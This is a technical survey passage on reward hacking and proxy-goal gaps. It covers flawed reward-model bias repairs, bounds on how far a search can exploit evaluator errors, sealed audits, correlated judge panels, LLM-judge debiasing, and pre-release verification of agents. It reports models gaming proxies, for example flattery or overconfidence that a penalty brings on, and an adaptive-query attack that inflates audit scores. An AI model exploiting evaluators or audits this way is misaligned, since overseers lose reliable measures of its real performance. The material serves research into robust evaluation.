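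This is possible because the trained model depends on the starting model. When training penalizes KL divergence from the starting model with strength β, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). An audit on other answers provides no information about those starting probabilities.

Suppose the quality q, length ℓ and confidence c of the starting model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1, and that β = 1. The true reward is q, the reward model gives q + 0.5ℓ, and the repair removes the 0.5ℓ term. Because the features are normal and the reward is linear, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward. The repair therefore changes average quality by −0.5 · Cov(ℓ, q) and average confidence by −0.5 · Cov(ℓ, c).

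| Cov(ℓ, q) in the starting model | Cov(ℓ, c) in the starting model | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Substitution |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

In all four rows the repaired reward model equals the true reward, so it scores perfectly in any audit. Quality falls in the last two rows because longer answers from those starting models tended to be better, so the reward for length had also raised quality. Rescaling the repaired reward would fix this. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish such cases from repairs that remove real information about quality, which rescaling usually can't restore.

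The proof assumes that the audit answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the developer audited the starting model's answers, they would see the covariances in the example. Standard benchmarks for reward models use fixed answers, so the theorem applies to them.

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in practice. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model with length penalties of three strengths, including zero, and repeated each run four times. With the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop. Training without the penalty left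 confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

They then re-examined two published repairs on five reward models. One repair reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and answer length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general instructions. This figure pools all prompts, like the overall correlation in Landesberg's study. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one. When the researchers used repaired models for best-of-n sampling, win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one. The pooled correlation did not show which repairs had failed.

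According to a second theorem, the developer can tell the outcomes apart by examining answers from the models trained before and after the repair, measuring the true reward on them, and tracking the other irrelevant features. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use the same quantities. The method takes a lot of work because it needs trusted scores on new answers, and it covers only the features that the developer thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues suggest best-of-n sampling or a short training run as a less demanding substitute for full training, with at least two different starting models. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user).

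Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases and found none that reported all this evidence. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or in the survey's tests. Another twelve reported a gain in true reward after optimization but did not track the other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the true reward after optimization.

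## Can the gap between the metric and the goal be bounded?

A valid holdout remains valid if its scoring rule is reversed, so validity alone cannot bound the gap between the metric and the goal. Each bound in the literature adds an assumption about the evaluator, the search or a trusted source of labels. How useful the bound is depends mostly on whether a developer can check that assumption.

### Limiting how far a search can move

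Suppose developers have measured an evaluator's errors on a reference distribution, such as a model's answers before optimization. A search then favours some of these outputs and drops others, multiplying each output's probability by a factor w. An output that becomes four times as likely has w = 4, and one that the search drops has w = 0.

Let e = M − G be the proxy gap of a single output, and let σ_e be the standard deviation of e over the reference. The apparent gain of the search is the rise in average M compared with the reference, and the true gain is the rise in average G. Bakshi and Bose proved that

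−σ_e · √χ² ≤ apparent gain − true gain ≤ σ_e · √χ²

where χ² is the reference average of (w − 1)². It is zero if the search changes nothing, and it grows as the search concentrates on fewer outputs. The proof takes four steps:

1. Each output's M exceeds its G by e. The apparent gain therefore exceeds the true gain by the average of e under the search minus the average of e under the reference.
2. Averaging under the search is the same as averaging under the reference with weights w, so this difference equals the reference average of (w − 1) · e.
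3. The weights average 1, so w − 1 averages 0, and subtracting the mean error ē from e changes nothing. The difference is the reference average of (w − 1) · (e − ē).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, which here are √χ² and σ_e.

An error that every output shares cancels in the third step, so only the spread of the errors matters.

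In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, the reference gives equal weight to 256 proposed plans. If the planner picks only the best plan, w is 256 for that plan and 0 for the others, so χ² = 256²/256 − 1 = 255 and the factor √χ² is about 16. If the planner spreads the weight equally over the top 64 plans, w is 4 for a quarter of the plans and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 16/4 − 1 = 3 and the factor is about 1.7.

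Suppose the scores of the 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, and σ_e is 3 points.

| Plans that share the weight | √χ² | Apparent gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 11.6 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 47.9 | −33.8 |

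The last row allows for an evaluator that overrates one plan by 48 points and is almost exactly right about the rest, because the spread of its errors, σ_e, is still only 3 points. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a bound based on KL divergence applies. The factor for the single best plan then falls from 16 to √(2 · ln 256), or about 3.3, and the guaranteed gain would be about 4 points.

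The spread of the evaluator's errors, σ_e, can be hard to measure. If an evaluator overrates one output in 10,000 by 100 points and is right about the others, σ_e is about 1. A developer who checks 100 random outputs will miss the overrated one 99% of the time and estimate σ_e as 0.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the apparent gain to √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors have as large a standard deviation as the scores, no selection can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. Otherwise, the best guarantee comes from weighting each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and giving plans below the cutoff no weight. Bakshi and Bose show that a positive guarantee is possible exactly when scores and true values correlate positively across the proposed plans.

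*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar bound to train policies. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the reference policy, and scale both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. Then

true gain ≥ r · (apparent gain) − √(1 − r²) · √χ²

With r = 0.8, an apparent gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of 0.4 if √χ² is 2, but does not guarantee any true gain if √χ² is 3. The training method maximizes this kind of guaranteed gain instead of the proxy score.

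Wahi states the general pattern that if no policy at distance d from the starting model can have a proxy gap above ε(d), then a search limited to distance D cannot produce a gap above ε(D). This follows almost directly from the definitions, and Wahi leaves estimating ε for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

Randomizing the choice of answer also limits how much a search can exploit the evaluator's errors. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a differentially private version of best-of-n sampling, which doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. If the evaluator's errors are normal with standard deviation σ_r and the method's noise scale is σ, the average error of the chosen answer approaches σ_r²/σ as n grows. With σ_r = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2, whereas the average error under ordinary best-of-n grows without limit. The result depends on the errors being normal,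 since Kwa and colleagues showed that large errors can remain despite a KL penalty when the errors are heavy-tailed.

All of these bounds compare the search with a reference, so a poor reference makes them less useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits performance, while loosening the constraint lets the new policy exploit the proxy again.

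### A planner that calibrates its own search

Bakshi and Bose turned the χ² bound into a planning rule. It sets how much weight the planner gives to each of its 256 variants of the imitation policy's plan:

1. Before the robot starts work, someone who can judge the true return ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Let c be the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order.
2. Estimate the correlation between scores and true returns as ρ = sin(π · (c − ½)), a formula that is exact for jointly normal variables.
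3. At each control step, take the standard deviation of the 256 scores and multiply it by √(1 − ρ²) to estimate σ_e.
4. If ρ is zero or negative, weight all proposals equally. Otherwise, choose the cutoff and weights that give the largest guaranteed gain.

If the scorer orders half the pairs correctly, ρ is 0 and the planner doesn't search. If it orders 80% correctly, ρ is 0.81 and the estimated error spread is 59% of the spread of the scores, which is close to the example in the table.

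The researchers tested the rule with rankings from the simulator's true returns, repeating the calibration with five separate sets of 100 pairs for each task.

| Task (500 simulated labels) | Imitation policy | Equal weights | Hard search, same scorers | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 898 | 852 | 611 | 840 |
| Sliding a plate | 1,111 | 1,051 | 351 | 959 |

The calibrated planner succeeded in every run on both tasks and kept 94% and 86% of the imitation policy's return. It prevented a collapse but did slightly worse than equal weights, so a developer would have done better here by not searching. With the scorer trained on human labels, all five calibrations led the planner not to search. The rule beat the imitation policy on the hopping robot (a return of 539 against 502) and fell short of it on the running robot. On the window task, where search helps, the rule's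 caution reduced the return somewhat.

Part of the shortfall arises because the theorem covers the choice among proposals at one moment, but not what happens when the planner replans at the next step. The rule also uses one estimate of ρ for all situations, and the scorer may rank proposals less accurately in some of them. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true error spread at each of 2,042 states, the rule's choice of plan never lost true return. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but in its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations.

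The rule cannot detect errors that the scorer shares with the person who calibrates it. Such errors may explain some of its failures when the same researcher labelled the training pairs and ranked the proposals. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5, the true returns 4 and the scorer's errors 3, so the correlation between scores and true returns is 0.8. Suppose the labeller's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If they are unrelated to the scorer's errors, the estimated correlation is 0.72, and the planner uses an error spread of 3.5 and searches less hard than it could. If they are a smaller copy of the scorer's errors, the estimated correlation is 0.98, and the planner uses an error spread of 0.9 and searches much too hard.

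### Scoring with gold labels

A developer can remove the proxy gap by scoring with gold labels. If these labels are unbiased, the average gold score equals the goal (M = G), and only the sampling gap remains. The guarantees of methods for reusing a holdout then apply to the goal.

The bit-counting bound shows how many labels this takes. Suppose a search runs for 100 rounds and gets one bit of feedback in each, and the developer wants no gold score to overstate the goal by more than 0.05, with 95% confidence. The required number is

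n = (101 · ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 14,600

Covering errors in both directions takes about 140 more labels. If the developer stops after at most ten "yes" answers, about 7,200 labels are enough because fewer sequences of answers are possible.

The amount of labeling work depends on whether a label applies to a question or to one candidate's answer. In image classification, a label gives the right answer to a question, so the same 14,600 labels can score every candidate. At five minutes per label, they would take about 1,200 hours to produce. But when models write essays or legal analysis, an expert has to grade each candidate's answers separately, so 101 candidates answering 14,600 questions would require about 1.5 million gradings.

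Reusing the questions then makes little sense unless questions are scarce. If the developer draws new questions for each candidate, about 1,520 gradings per candidate give the same guarantee, for a total of 154,000, a tenth as many as reuse requires. When labels describe questions, reuse instead saves about nine-tenths of the labels.

Most developers would instead guide the search with a cheap evaluator and occasionally check candidates against gold labels. Ten such checks, each returning one bit, require about 2,100 questions by the same formula. The search can still go wrong between checks by following the cheap evaluator, but the developer can return to the last candidate that passed.

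The guarantee depends on the labels being unbiased. Random mistakes do limited damage. If a grader marks a tenth of all answers wrongly, whatever their quality, a candidate with 85% accuracy scores 0.78 and one with 50% still scores 0.50. The candidates stay in the right order, but the difference between their scores shrinks by a fifth, so detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many labels. A consistent bias is worse because the search can exploit it, and limiting the feedback doesn't prevent this.

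Sources that people treat as gold can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two held-out models, each used as a stand-in for true quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must be a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, where developers most need gold labels because no answer key exists.

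### Sealed audits

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to reward an agent for learning. Curiosity rewards are often based on how much an agent's predictions improve on its own recent experience, which it can partly choose. Mittal and Gupta instead measure improvement on a fixed set of audit cases that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. After each update, the agent's reward is the decrease in its loss on these cases, which is negative if the loss rises.

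If L_0, L_1, …, L_T are the audit losses after successive updates, the total reward is

(L_0 − L_1) + (L_1 − L_2) + … + (L_(T−1) − L_T) = L_0 − L_T

The intermediate losses cancel, so the total reward depends only on the first and last measurements, and the agent cannot earn reward by forgetting something and learning it again. If every model the agent could reach has a measured loss on the finite audit sample within Δ of its true audit loss, the reward overstates the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the run.

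Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when one of the conditions fails, using a set of grid puzzles and small simulated cases.

| Broken condition | Reward or measured progress | True audit progress |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps gains but pays nothing for losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The agent scores itself on material it selects | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The agent trains on the 24 audit cases | 2.39 | −1.50 |

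Another attack made 8,000 adaptive queries to an audit set of 200 cases. When the host returned exact scores, the reward overstated true progress by 3.24, about twice the calculated threshold of 2Δ = 1.64. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs. Rounded scores, the Ladder and a single final release each reduced the gap to zero, and scoring on fresh subsamples reduced it to 1.37.

The failure is consistent with the theorem, because the threshold of 1.64 is the union bound for 8,000 models fixed in advance, and Δ is too large to be useful when it has to cover every model an adaptive attacker can reach. The claim that adaptivity over time carries no penalty is therefore true only after someone has shown that the audit sample is accurate for every model the agent could reach. Showing this takes the same work as protecting any reused holdout.

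The theorem bounds the sampling gap, with the audit loss as M. If the audit loss were the share of answers that the judge from the worked example fails, an agent that is right half the time and learned to add the phrase would receive a reward of 0.40 without becoming more accurate. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't show that the audit measures what a deployer cares about.

Their own audit scores predictions against real outcomes, which leaves less room for such exploits than a judge does, but still some. In one test, they rescaled a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Its audit loss changed, but its accuracy stayed the same in all 20 runs.

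### Several evaluators

If one judge has a bias, a developer may hope that other judges will outvote it. Afrin and Shihab worked out when this helps. Suppose J judges make errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between any two judges. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

which is the variance that J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ) independent judges would have. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to ρ = 0.56. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth less than 1.8 independent judges.

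If a panel's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, picking the best of K candidates overstates quality by at most √(2v · ln K) on average, apart from any error that is the same for all answers to a prompt. When each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 and K = 256, the limit is 3.3 for one judge, 2.7 for four correlated judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 1.7 for four independent judges. The bound extends to adaptive search only if the errors stay centred and equally light-tailed given everything the search has already seen. A search that has found a phrase the judge overrates violates this condition.

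Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. If an answer's true quality were 10 points lower than people thought, and every judge overrated it by 10 points more, all the scores would stay the same, and so would every measure of disagreement. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a developer cannot detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone and needs outside information about quality.

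If the outside source is noisy, its mistakes look like an error that all the judges share. Two outside sources solve this if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. A guarantee built on this idea was tested on 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. It was valid but useless, because its allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance it was meant to bound was about 0.017. A useful result would need an estimated 100,000 pairs.

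In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. More complex ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

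Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments give evidence about when disagreement between scorers is informative. They trained five scorers and subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which penalizes plans the scorers disagree about. With simulated labels, this raised the drawer return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, the return was 261, and the drawer opened once. The scorers had learned from the same labels, and their disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

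### Correcting a known bias

Before developers can subtract a judge's preference for long answers, they have to estimate its size. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that comparisons between answers don't contain the necessary information. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

(θ_A + c · x_A) − (θ_B + c · x_B)

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and c is the judge's preference for length. Now lower c by any amount and raise the quality of every long answer by the same amount. The log-odds of every comparison are unchanged. If a judge prefers the long answer by one unit, the long answer may be better by one unit, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased.

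More comparisons don't help to estimate c. Xu and colleagues analysed 48 sets of verdicts from four judges and found that the comparisons gave no evidence for one value of c over another in any set, even when their number was increased 26-fold. Statistical software still reports an estimate of c, but the estimate comes from the prior, which in effect assumes that length and quality are unrelated.

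Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built test sets in which length was unrelated to quality, and used 15 judges to find the five best of 30 answers. With the correction, five cheaper judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the top five. The correction made little difference for the strongest judges, which already ranked the answers almost perfectly, though the researchers tested some of these on only one or two sets. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to get higher ratings, and the correction reduced the share found from 52% to 43%.

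In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. A developer needs trusted labels to tell whether a task is above that threshold, and even those labels can have the same biases as the judge. The correction also lowered the measured result on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked the answers. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 itself ranks detailed answers higher, so the drop could reflect a real loss of quality or a bias that the reference ranking shares with the judge.

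One solution is to write a short and a long version of each answer. When a judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel, leaving the judge's preference for length. In tests, this made c measurable in every set. But the method assumes that the extra words add no quality, and whoever writes the long version has to ensure this.

The other solution is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. Xu and colleagues tested this check 6,000 times for each number of labels. With 10 or more labels, it never turned on a harmful correction, which puts the failure rate below about 6% per set with 95% confidence. With 40 labels, it turned on the helpful correction 59% of the time. Forty labels from a strong model cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's verdicts. A few labels are enough because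 they are used only to decide whether to correct a fixed judge, not to certify every candidate in a long search.

Even a successful correction addresses only the bias the developer had in mind. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others. If a reward model favours flattery as well as length, a length penalty could encourage flattery.

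### Verifying an agent before deployment

The same limit on evidence applies when a developer decides whether to release an updated agent. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) considers an update that passes every stored test. The update stays safe after release in one world, but in another, different people start using a sensitive function and the update harms a small group of them. If the test records are identical in both worlds, any decision rule based on those records behaves the same way in both.

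Suppose the rule releases the update with probability p, holds it back with probability q and abstains with probability r. It is wrong with probability p in the harmful world and q in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of p and q is at least (1 − r)/2. A rule that abstains 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. A rule that flips a fair coin whenever it doesn't abstain reaches this limit, so the records don't help tell these two worlds apart.

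Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of worlds, covering access permissions, scheduling and shared servers. All nine rules they tested, including one based on a reused holdout, made identical decisions in both worlds of every pair. They designed the pairs to have this property, so the result doesn't show how often real audits leave out the decisive fact.

New evidence from after the release can separate the worlds. Behera and Payal's monitor records whether each user in a predefined group suffers harm. It approves the update when the upper confidence limit for every group is at or below a threshold, rejects it when any group's lower limit is above the threshold, and otherwise reports that it cannot decide. With G groups and an error allowance α, the margin after n outcomes from one group is

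√( ln(2G · n(n + 1)/α) / 2n )

which allows the developer to check the results at any time. With two groups and α = 0.05, the monitor needs about 4,200 outcomes from a group whose harm rate is 5 points away from the threshold. If that group makes up 2% of users, this means observing about 210,000 users, some of whom the update may already have harmed.

With 20,000 observations per world, the monitor reached the right decision in all 272 pairs. In a second experiment, Behera and Payal varied the distance from the threshold, the size of the affected group and the share of outcomes the monitor could see. Within 20,000 observations, it became reliable in only 4 of the 18 combinations. Its guarantee assumes that harm rates stay stable, that outcomes don't go missing because of the harm, and that the developer listed the right groups in advance. An unlisted group could suffer harm without affecting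 the decision.
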